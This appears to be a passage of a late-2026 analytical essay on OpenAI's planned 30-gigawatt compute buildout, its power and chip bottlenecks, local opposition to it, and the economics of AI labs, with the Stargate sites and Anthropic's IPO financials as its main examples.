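The United States uses a little over 4,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. If all 30 gigawatts were there and ran at full load, OpenAI alone would use 263 terawatt-hours, or about 6% of that. A government-backed study cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* found that all American data centers together used 4.4% in 2023 and projected 6.7–12% by 2028. OpenAI's 263 terawatt-hours would be less than 1% of the 28,600 that the world consumed in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

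In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expects the world's data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. In November 2026 the agency was still warning that demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The projected increase of 465 terawatt-hours covers every company in every country, including data centers not used for AI. If the new capacity runs at 71% on average, the increase corresponds to about 75 gigawatts, and OpenAI's plan would take 40% of it.

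The IEA left its projection almost unchanged from 2025, despite booming investment, because it expects equipment shortages to hold back construction. The projection is not a physical limit, and the agency sees more room for growth after 2030, once manufacturers have expanded.

### Abilene and the other Stargate sites

Stargate is the $500 billion building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found activity at seven American sites, of which only Abilene was running. Together, the sites were planned to have more than 9 gigawatts of capacity, comparable to New York City's peak demand.

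| Site | Planned site power | Main power source | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site, type unknown | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid | Late 2028 |
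| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Grid | Unknown |

Crusoe began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024 and had the first building running by late September 2025, which Cleanview calls the fastest construction it has measured. The third and fourth buildings took longer. According to their permits, they should have been ready in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that they started up in late May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported in June that they were not yet online. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of servers. It gave no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimates that they were running by 1 November, which would bring Abilene to its full 1.2 gigawatts.

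In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Abilene to pass one gigawatt of site power in July 2026, so the site was about four months late. Satellite images can also overstate progress, because a building may look finished before the equipment inside is working. On 17 April, Epoch AI reported that Abilene was running at 0.6 gigawatts. Its *Changelog* records that it halved the figure five days later, after a post by Oracle.

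Besides the delays, problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the expansion in March and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 megawatts, which supports the suppliers' argument that they can find another tenant, at least while computing power is scarce. Amazon started building a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as Abilene. That site relied on the grid and passed one gigawatt in March 2026.

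OpenAI has since added much larger projects. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) describes a 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia. The price is about $9 billion per gigawatt, which presumably excludes the chips. In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Together with the Stargate sites, these projects total nearly 23 gigawatts at named locations, of which about 1.2 gigawatts is running. OpenAI also rents capacity in other companies' data centers, including Microsoft's.

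### What builders have to wait for

Data center developers apply to the local utility for grid power. The utility checks whether its power plants and lines can handle the extra load, and builds more if they cannot. Cleanview reports that the wait for a connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's largest utility temporarily stopped taking requests. A site that needs a new long-distance transmission line also has to wait for permits and construction along the whole route.

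Developers who give up on the grid usually turn to gas, but the most efficient gas plants also have waits of up to seven years. These combined-cycle plants use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a second turbine with steam. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, according to the IEA. The three companies that dominate the market for combined-cycle plants expanded just before demand collapsed in the early 2000s, and this time they have chosen to raise prices instead of expanding much.

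OpenAI's partners have therefore turned to other generating equipment. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines derived from aircraft engines for Abilene. In New Mexico, the developer plans 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and until recently powered mostly single commercial sites. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way* that VoltaGrid, the supplier at Shackelford, received a permit in November 2026 for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts.

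That is about 29% more than the 2 gigawatts the campus is expected to need. An isolated plant can't draw power from the grid when an engine fails, so developers must build 30% to 70% more generating capacity than they use, the IEA calculates. They also need batteries, because the power AI servers draw can change by more than half of its maximum within a second.

Either kind of supply needs transformers, which lower the voltage to a level the site's equipment can use. Abilene's first two buildings could run from an existing 200-megawatt substation, but the full campus needed a new one-gigawatt substation, which did not look complete until July 2026. Slides from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) plot delays for transformers, turbines, grid connections and transmission lines on a scale of two to six years.

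The same chart includes two bottlenecks in making the chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. An AI processor has to read enormous amounts of data quickly, so manufacturers mount it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins the two with thousands of tiny connections, and only specialized factories can do it. The processor is unusable without both the memory and the packaging. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Until then, an AI company can get more memory by outbidding others, but that leaves less for them.

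### Local opposition and household electricity bills

In a Gallup survey from March 2026, cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centers in their area. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Michigan site. Electricity bills became an issue in the November midterm elections, according to Barrett's *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). Among 34 newly elected governors, Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 35% supported bans or moratoriums and another 59% supported regulation or conditions. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* expected the election results to slow construction.

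Data centers can raise or lower household electricity bills. Utilities recover the cost of power plants and lines from all their customers. If a region has spare capacity, a data center helps pay for equipment that already exists, and each customer's share falls. If the utility has to build more, households may pay part of the cost, depending on how regulators divide it. The IEA adds that developers often request larger connections than they initially need, then fill their buildings gradually. A utility may therefore build for demand that arrives late, or never arrives if the tenant changes its plans, as OpenAI did with the Abilene expansion.

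OpenAI and its partners answer that they will pay for much of the power supply themselves. SB Energy plans to fund new generation for most of the Milam County campus. In Michigan, the utility DTE will supply all the power, but the project will finance a supporting battery system. At least six of the seven Stargate sites will cool their chips with water in a closed loop, which avoids evaporation but uses more electricity. Collins reports that OpenAI has offered commitments to residents in Georgia. The company has also considered renaming its data centers, according to *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026).

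Google has taken a similar approach in the Texas Panhandle, where it is pairing a data center with more than a gigawatt of its own wind, solar, batteries and gas (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*). On-site generation spares other customers the cost of new lines and plants, but it can draw other objections because gas engines pollute the air nearby and need pipelines. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked the pipeline intended for OpenAI's site there, and environmental groups want a longer federal permit review, which could delay the project by years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected in September that the site would reach full size in late 2028.

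Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause data center permits when she takes office on 19 January 2027, but she says she cannot stop projects that already have them. The state approved about 5 gigawatts of on-site gas plants in a single week in November, including most of Shackelford's. Developers in the state now hold permits for about 26 gigawatts, and Thomas expects another 4 to 8 before the inauguration. A pause would mainly affect projects planned for the end of the decade.

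Far more projects have permits than have started construction. The IEA found that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. It expects 15–27 gigawatts of such plants to be powering data centers worldwide by 2030.

### What could be running by 2030

Among the data centers that Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Construction has begun at all the Stargate sites, so most of them would be finished before the end of 2030 even if they ran a year past their projected dates.

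| Promise | Capacity | Position in late 2026 | By the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1.2 GW | Probably complete | Running |
| Other six Stargate sites | About 8.4 GW | Early construction in April | Likely, though New Mexico is doubtful |
| Georgia | 3.2 GW | Announced in July | Possible if power arrives on time |
| SB Energy campus | 10 GW | Leased in August | Probably only part |
| OpenAI's full plan | 30 GW | Mostly unbuilt | Very unlikely |

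These judgments assume that OpenAI can pay and that the shortages ease roughly when the IEA expects. To reach 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to add six or seven gigawatts every year, or about one site the size of Abilene every two months. But Altman's eight-year period runs to 2033, so OpenAI could miss the 2030 date and still be on schedule.

The $856 billion that OpenAI projected in July for 2026–2030 is more realistic. At a rent of $12–14 billion per gigawatt a year, it would pay for an average of 12 to 14 gigawatts over the five years. OpenAI is starting well below that average, so it would need perhaps 20 gigawatts or more by 2030. The Stargate and Georgia sites would supply nearly 13, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that the Microsoft contract covers about 7. The projection is therefore physically possible, but there would be little spare capacity if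 another site ran into New Mexico's problems.

Construction could also speed up. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to have built about 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027, up from 2 at the end of 2026. They point to its gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, which grew from about 495 megawatts to more than 1,200 between February and July 2026. If SpaceX succeeds, the IEA's projection is probably too low, and 30 gigawatts for OpenAI by the early 2030s would be much more plausible. But SpaceX would need the same turbines and memory as OpenAI's suppliers, so until manufacturers expand, its faster construction would leave less of both for OpenAI.

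## OpenAI's case: more compute brings revenue, then AGI

OpenAI's executives want tens of gigawatts because they expect computing power to pay for itself and eventually to produce AGI. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, describes the commercial part of this as a "flywheel". With AGI added at the end, the argument runs:

1. More compute makes models more capable.
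2. More capable models attract more customers and more revenue.
3. Revenue, together with investors' money, buys more compute.
4. Enough turns of this cycle lead to AGI.

Friar's essay covers the first three steps and never mentions AGI. The last step comes from Altman and from OpenAI documents such as *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which describes Stargate as the foundation "required to deliver the benefits of AGI". An investor could therefore accept the cycle as a business plan without believing it leads to AGI.

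People usually argue for the first step from scaling laws, but Altman has lately stressed the compute that a model uses after training. On a podcast in October 2026, he said that a few years earlier it was hard to get much help from spending more than a dollar of computing on one problem. GPT-4 could write 100,000 tokens and still not deliver a complete program. Reasoning models could benefit from more compute, and teams of agents can benefit from even more. OpenAI spent about $10 million of computing on its proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the flow of fluids, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). Altman thinks the amount of compute that can usefully go into a single problem is growing exponentially. The proof is good evidence that more compute can increase capability, at least in mathematics, but it isn't evidence about revenue, because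 OpenAI itself paid for the work.

### What a gigawatt earns

For the link between compute and revenue, Friar gave three years of figures.

| Year | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | Over $10 billion |

At $10 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, the 30 gigawatts in Altman's plan would bring in about $300 billion a year, six times OpenAI's annualized revenue in late November 2026.

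That revenue would probably not cover the rent. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the rent of a gigawatt at $12–14 billion a year, so 30 gigawatts would cost $360–420 billion a year before salaries. By Epoch AI's estimate, owning the same capacity would cost about $255 billion a year, but Friar says OpenAI keeps its balance sheet light by "partnering rather than owning". The comparison is rough, partly because she doesn't say whether her gigawatts measure servers or whole sites. Still, if a gigawatt earns $10 billion and rents for $12 billion, growth increases OpenAI's losses, which investors have to cover.

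The ratio is also less steady than it looks. If the 2023 figures could be off by 0.05 gigawatts and $0.5 billion in either direction, the ratio could be as low as $6 billion per gigawatt or as high as $17 billion. Gigawatts also measure electricity, and newer chips do more calculations per watt, so OpenAI's computing grew faster than its gigawatts did and its revenue per calculation must have fallen.

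Revenue per gigawatt is the product of three quantities:

revenue per gigawatt = share of capacity serving customers × tokens per gigawatt × revenue per token

OpenAI can point to progress in how many tokens it gets from its computing capacity. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that one of the company's own models helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%, and that other changes made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI has also designed a chip, Jalapeño, which in tests on three public models produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt, at its peak, as the commercial systems it was compared with. If all of OpenAI's capacity improved that much and prices held, a gigawatt would earn $15–19 billion, comfortably more than the rent.

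Prices are unlikely to hold, because competitors are improving their chips and software too. Altman expects OpenAI to be able to repeat the Navier–Stokes proof for a hundredth of the original cost within a year. He relies on higher demand to make up for lower prices. At Stanford in June 2026 he compared AI with electricity, which people would use more of if it became ten times cheaper, and imagined each person running ten or even a hundred agents at once (reported by 李, in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则，而智能将成为人类社会的下一代公用事业*). But after a tenfold price cut, revenue rises only if customers use more than ten times as much. They will almost certainly use more, but whether they use that much more depends on what the extra agents would do for them.

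OpenAI planned to replace prices per token with a single price per task, which would have let it keep the savings when a model needed fewer tokens. According to Huxiu, customers objected strongly because they did not want a price they couldn't inspect.

### Whether compute causes revenue

Friar wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers, as measured by revenue, "directly tracks available compute", and that the company would have grown faster with more compute. Her figures are consistent with that, but they would look much the same if revenue growth were causing the growth in compute, since a company with three times as many customers needs roughly three times as many chips to serve them. Any two quantities that triple every year also keep a constant ratio, whether or not they are connected. Her figures cover only three years.

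Friar's essay suggests that causation runs in both directions. She writes that "capital is committed in tranches against real demand signals", meaning that OpenAI buys capacity in stages as demand appears. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) interprets this as tying data center investment to growth milestones. If so, compute and revenue rose together partly because OpenAI bought more compute as demand grew. Better models could also have raised both, by attracting customers and persuading investors to pay for chips.

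Some evidence supports Friar. Altman says that in early 2025 OpenAI was buying compute on a large scale without knowing whether revenue would follow, so it was not simply waiting for customers. Friar also says that a shortage of chips delayed the video generator Sora. More chips in 2024 would have brought Sora out earlier, but they might not have earned OpenAI much, since it stopped prioritizing Sora in 2026.

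A better test would use changes in capacity unrelated to demand, such as the outages and construction delays at Abilene. If compute limits revenue, sales should have slowed when capacity was missing and caught up when it arrived. OpenAI has the monthly figures needed for this comparison but has not published them.

### Whether the ratio held in 2026

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the ratio for 2026, because the company has not said how much capacity it is running. In April it announced that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that this capacity was under contract and most of the buildings did not exist yet. Dividing revenue by 10 gigawatts would make the ratio appear to have halved. Friar's September essay repeated the argument about the cycle but gave no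 new figure for compute or revenue.

If the ratio of revenue to compute has held, OpenAI would need to be running about 5 gigawatts to match its annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November. That is 3 gigawatts more than in 2025. Abilene can account for well under 1 gigawatt of the increase. The rest would have to be in data centers belonging to Microsoft and other suppliers, which is possible but can't be checked.

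Revenue has grown a little more slowly than before. If it had kept tripling every year, it would have reached about $55 billion by late November. Revenue also barely changed in October and November, although Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings at Abilene came into use in those months. Those buildings hold about 0.2 gigawatts of servers, which at Friar's ratio should add $2 billion, too little to show up clearly in a total of $50 billion. OpenAI may also have used them for training. The flat revenue is a reason to doubt the second premise, since OpenAI had released a much more capable model in September. But two months is a short time for businesses to change what they buy.

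### How a modest margin could pay for training

In July 2026, the podcaster Patrick O'Shaughnessy asked Altman about distillation, the practice of training a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. If rivals can copy a model that way, its developer may never recover the cost of training it. Altman answered that this was not among his ten biggest worries. As 龙 reports, he argued that what matters is how large the inference business is compared with the cost of training, and that modest margins on trillions of dollars of revenue would be enough.

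OpenAI pays to train a model once and can then sell it any number of times. If training costs T a year and the profit margin on inference is m, the company breaks even on training and inference together when annual revenue reaches T/m. If training costs $50 billion a year, OpenAI would need $100 billion of revenue at a 50% margin, or $500 billion at a 10% margin. So OpenAI could still cover these costs if cheap imitators forced it to lower its prices somewhat, provided its market became large enough.

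In August 2025, he had already told reporters that OpenAI made money on inference and would be very profitable without the cost of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). If that was right, m was positive and revenue was too small. But T keeps changing as OpenAI trains new models, and GPT-6 Astra required the company's largest training run so far. A lab that stopped training would earn high profits only until its customers moved to a better model.

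Training may also take a growing share of the chips. In *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the chip analyst of that name, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a coming shift from inference to training as AI systems begin to improve their successors. Chips used for training bring in no revenue that year, so revenue per gigawatt would fall just when OpenAI needed it to rise. In OpenAI's favor, the two men expect it and Anthropic to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because both make more money from it than other buyers and can outbid them.

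Trillions of dollars of revenue would also take far more capacity than OpenAI has planned. At $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt, a single trillion requires 100 gigawatts, more than the growth that the IEA expects in all the world's data centers between 2025 and 2030. Altman has something of that size in mind. Colossus, which publishes O'Shaughnessy's podcast, mentions a plan to build a gigawatt of new capacity every week, which would reach 100 gigawatts in about two years. That is roughly eight times the pace OpenAI would need to complete its 30 gigawatts by 2030, and even that slower pace looks very unlikely. If Altman is right about margins, it will be in the 2030s.

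### Why OpenAI spread out and then narrowed

OpenAI was not always sure of this argument. Altman said its greatest worry in early 2025 was that it was buying huge amounts of compute and the revenue might not come. It started consumer apps, media products and other lines of business partly so that it could still use the chips profitably if demand for its models grew slowly.

Revenue across the industry then grew so steeply that Altman now finds the worry absurd. He says OpenAI's mistakes were buying too little compute and trying to do too many things. In a post quoted by ThePrint (2026), he admitted that the past year had not been OpenAI's best and called this "mostly my fault". The company has since returned to what he considers its real business, selling AI that other companies can build on.

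Sora was one of the products OpenAI cut. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview, Brockman said that the video model and the GPT series were separate branches of technology and that OpenAI found it very hard to pursue both. Speech could stay because it was a variation on the same GPT model. Research on Sora continues, but for robotics.

Concentrating on one family of models makes the cycle more efficient, since a single training run can improve the chatbot, the coding tools and everything outside developers build on the models. It is also riskier, because nearly all of OpenAI's products, including its subscriptions and advertising, now depend on the GPT models staying ahead of Anthropic's and Google's. Altman concedes that intelligence is becoming a commodity, but expects OpenAI's scale, low costs, familiar brand and place in customers' daily work to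 protect the company.

### Altman's dates for AGI

Altman wrote in a January 2025 essay that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but he didn't say when it would do so (quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is “Confident We Know How to Build AGI”*). He also admitted that month that the term "AGI" was of limited use. OpenAI grades its progress in five levels, and he said some people would call each of them AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

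| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Altman | OpenAI knows how to build AGI |
| June 2025 | Altman | "We are past the event horizon" |
| July 2026 | Altman | AGI is very close, but some abilities are missing |
| August 2026 | Altman | OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026 |
| September 2026 | Brockman | He personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI |
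| December 2026 | Altman | "On the eve of the singularity" |

The progression was less smooth than the table suggests. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI published principles under Altman's name that mentioned AGI only in passing, which TechRadar found curious for a company founded to build it. TechRadar also reported that by June OpenAI had returned to the term, announcing that it wanted to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and to automate a significant part of its research by March 2028.

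In July Altman said he found it hard to name things the current model, GPT-5.6, could not do, but he named two. It could not keep learning in real time or carry out complex physical tasks on its own. A month later, in interviews for Heath's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (2026), published by TIME, he predicted that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

These two statements are hard to reconcile. In July he expected robotics to have its equivalent of the ChatGPT launch in two or three years, so robots should still lag at physical work at the end of 2026. Either he expected robots to improve much faster than he had said, or the system he described in August did not need to do physical work. The second is more likely, and it makes the prediction easier to fulfill.

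As of 7 December 2026, Altman had not announced that OpenAI had such a system, so the prediction was still open for a few more weeks. Brockman's belief that OpenAI has reached AGI was a personal opinion about Astra, and Fried reports that he left users to decide whether the model qualified. In a podcast released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control it. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold or date. If Altman declares the prediction fulfilled, outsiders will have trouble checking, because he chose the standard and OpenAI may never release the system.

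### What the speakers stand to gain

Everyone quoted here on OpenAI's behalf is trying to raise money for it or sell its products. Friar's essay on compute and revenue came out on 18 January 2026, less than six weeks before OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, and Tom's Hardware presented it as an effort to reassure investors. Altman gave his date for AGI shortly before OpenAI sought another $30 billion. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era while launching a model. Futurism wrote that the January 2025 essay fitted OpenAI's business proposition perfectly, since the company was telling investors that it could build economically valuable AI if they gave it enough money and computing power.

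These people also know more than anyone outside the company about what OpenAI's unreleased models can do, and the proofs it has published show that some of their confidence is justified. Their interest matters most for claims that nobody else can check, such as those about the capacity OpenAI is running, its margin on inference and the system Altman promised for the end of the year. An audited prospectus would settle or nearly settle the questions of capacity and margin.

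Altman's most recent remarks fit the sales pitch less well. He said in the December podcast that he was not very confident that recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help, would go well for people. He wants limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go", and on how much more intelligent than people models may become. Such limits could favor OpenAI by holding back competitors, and he had warned in July that any slowdown must not look like regulatory capture or collusion between the leading labs. But they would also restrict what OpenAI could do with its own compute. This matters to any investor counting on the cycle to continue well past AGI, because Altman no longer thinks it should run without a limit.

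## The case that coding and other products can pay without AGI

OpenAI's cycle of compute, capability and revenue could work even if it never led to AGI. On this view, AI is a valuable but ordinary technology, and the industry can fund itself from what customers pay for it. The best-known account of the general idea is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call even important technologies such as electricity and the internet "normal", because people stayed in control of them and took decades to absorb them.

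Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which is usually the slowest. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. If AI follows a similar course, companies could keep finding new uses for today's models long after models stopped improving. A lab's sales could then grow without another breakthrough, while it spent less on training.

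But Narayanan and Kapoor write about AI's effects on society and the policies that suit it, and do not endorse the labs' budgets. Slow adoption makes it harder for a company to pay for five-year contracts. To justify the spending, an optimist also has to argue that a few products will spread much faster than the rest and bring in enough money early. Coding assistants are the best candidate because programmers already work on computers, can try a new tool the day it comes out, and can check much of its output by running it.

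### Anthropic's sales and costs

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and it is the first company to go public whose main business is building frontier models. Its prospectus therefore has the best financial evidence available. Auditors check the annual accounts, and although the 2026 figures are unaudited, investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
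|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the annual total minus the other three quarters. Revenue in the first two quarters of 2026 totaled $16.3 billion, about 14 times the revenue of a year earlier.

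Anthropic's costs grew much more slowly than its revenue. Parekh calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that revenue in that quarter was nearly 15 times what it had been a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in any quarter it has disclosed, even after paying for research and the training of new models.

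Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company gave two main reasons. It spent $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and it recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching charitable donations. Anthropic would have broken even if the short-term compute had cost about 11% less.

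Anthropic prefers an adjusted operating margin, which fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. This margin excludes both the donation charges and the cost of shares given to employees. But those shares are part of employees' pay, and other shareholders bear the cost because their stakes shrink. A fairer measure excludes only the donations, which gives a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. That is still a good result for a company growing this fast.

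Anthropic's operations also brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, although Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes that the timing of customers' and suppliers' payments helped. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had used up less than $10 billion of investors' money to build the business. That figure somewhat understates the capital the business needed, because suppliers paid to build most of the data centers Anthropic rents.

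### Why the $80.7 billion loss used almost no cash

In *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, Nolan (2026) writes that Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. This is one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. About $72.4 billion of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and similar instruments.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through such a note, and the company's value then triples, so the shares the investor can claim are worth $3 billion. Under the accounting method Anthropic uses, the company raises the debt on its books to $3 billion and records the $2 billion increase as a loss, although it has paid nobody. The debt disappears when the note turns into shares. Anthropic's reported loss therefore grew as investors valued the company more highly.

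Another $8.7 billion of non-cash charges came from other financial instruments. The operating loss, which measures the business itself, was $693 million, less than 1% of the headline figure. The Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months, including a $94 billion accounting charge.

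### How much of the revenue comes from coding

Anthropic's accounts don't show how much revenue comes from Claude Code, its coding agent, because they divide revenue by how customers pay, and people can use Claude Code either through a subscription or by paying for the tokens they use. Usage-based sales brought in $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions brought in $3.2 billion, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026).

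Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year (quoted in Willison, 2026). That was about 13% of Anthropic's average annualized revenue in the first quarter. The figure leaves out programmers who use Claude through other companies' tools, such as the code editor Cursor. Claude Code's share may have changed a great deal since then, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled. SemiAnalysis, in *claude code is the inflection point*, expected the product to drive Anthropic's growth this year.

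There is even less evidence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates Codex's annualized revenue at $1 billion in January 2026, compared with $2 billion for Cursor. OpenAI's total annualized revenue was then a little over $20 billion, so Codex would have accounted for about 5%. The estimate predates most of this year's growth in coding agents, so it is too old to describe OpenAI now.

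According to Anthropic's prospectus, people on Claude Enterprise, its plan for large organizations, spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter if they didn't use Claude Code. The top 5% of Claude Code users on the plan spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. Because agents use so many tokens, sales could grow a lot if office workers began to use agents the way programmers do.

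Spending is concentrated among companies too. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. About 250 customers had each spent $10 million or more over twelve months, and more than 11,900 had spent at least $100,000. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times what they had spent a year earlier.

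The number of people using a coding tool is a poor guide to its revenue. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison calculated that his use of Claude Code and Codex in one month would have cost $2,180 at the labs' list prices for tokens. He paid $200 for two subscriptions. He had assumed that companies got similar discounts, but found that they didn't. The labs didn't necessarily lose money on him, since their costs are lower than their list prices, but companies that pay by use bring in far more per token.

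Evans (2026) reported that finance chiefs were unpleasantly surprised by their Claude Code bills, and that Uber had used up its entire 2026 AI budget within months. Anthropic will keep this revenue only if customers think the code is worth the price.

### Whether each model earns back its cost

In an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, Amodei explained how a lab can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. The lab pays to train a model one year and earns the money back the next, when it is also paying to train a much more expensive successor. The table uses his numbers and treats earnings as revenue minus the cost of running the model.

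| Year | Earnings from the finished model | Training cost of the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $100 million (model A) | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million (model A) | $1 billion (model B) | −$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion (model B) | None | +$2 billion |

Each model earns twice what it cost, and the company ends up $1.1 billion ahead. But if it spends $10 billion on a third model in year 3, it loses $8 billion that year, even though model B still earns twice what it cost.

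More generally, let r be what a model earns for each dollar of its training cost, and g the factor by which training costs grow from one model to the next. Then:

company's result = (r − g) × training cost of the previous model

With r = 2 and g = 10, the lab loses $8 for every dollar it spent on the previous model. It makes a profit once r is greater than g, either because models earn more or because training costs grow more slowly. An investor who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology can hope for slower cost growth. If larger models stop being worth the money, the lab trains fewer of them and keeps selling its existing models, as long as rivals don't offer something better.

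But the newest model is always by far the largest investment. If model B earned back only half its cost, the company would lose $500 million on it, five times what it made on model A. Profits from a series of earlier models would therefore do little to offset one expensive failure.

Epoch AI tested the idea on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (January 2026) by estimating OpenAI's revenue and costs for the roughly four months between the model's release in August 2025 and the release of GPT-5.2 in December. Revenue was about $6.1 billion and the compute needed to serve users cost about $3.2 billion, leaving about $2.9 billion. Staff, marketing and administration cost more than that, so OpenAI lost money on operations even before counting research costs.

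OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. If all of that was the cost of GPT-5, r was about 0.6, well below the 2 in Amodei's example. At the same rate of earnings, the model would have needed about seven months on sale to cover the research, ignoring staff and marketing. Epoch AI based its estimates on press reports and partial disclosures. The true cost of GPT-5 was probably lower, because some of the research also helped OpenAI build later models. Still, on these estimates GPT-5 did not pay for itself before OpenAI replaced it.

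Evans considers it clear that labs make money on inference, and GPT-5 is consistent with that. Anthropic met a harder test in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue covered the cost of training new models as well as running existing ones. This doesn't conflict with the GPT-5 result, which is a year old and comes from a company with a huge number of free users. Together, the two findings suggest that a lab selling mainly to businesses can earn back its research costs, at least while its sales are growing several times faster than its computing bill.

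### Gross and net revenue

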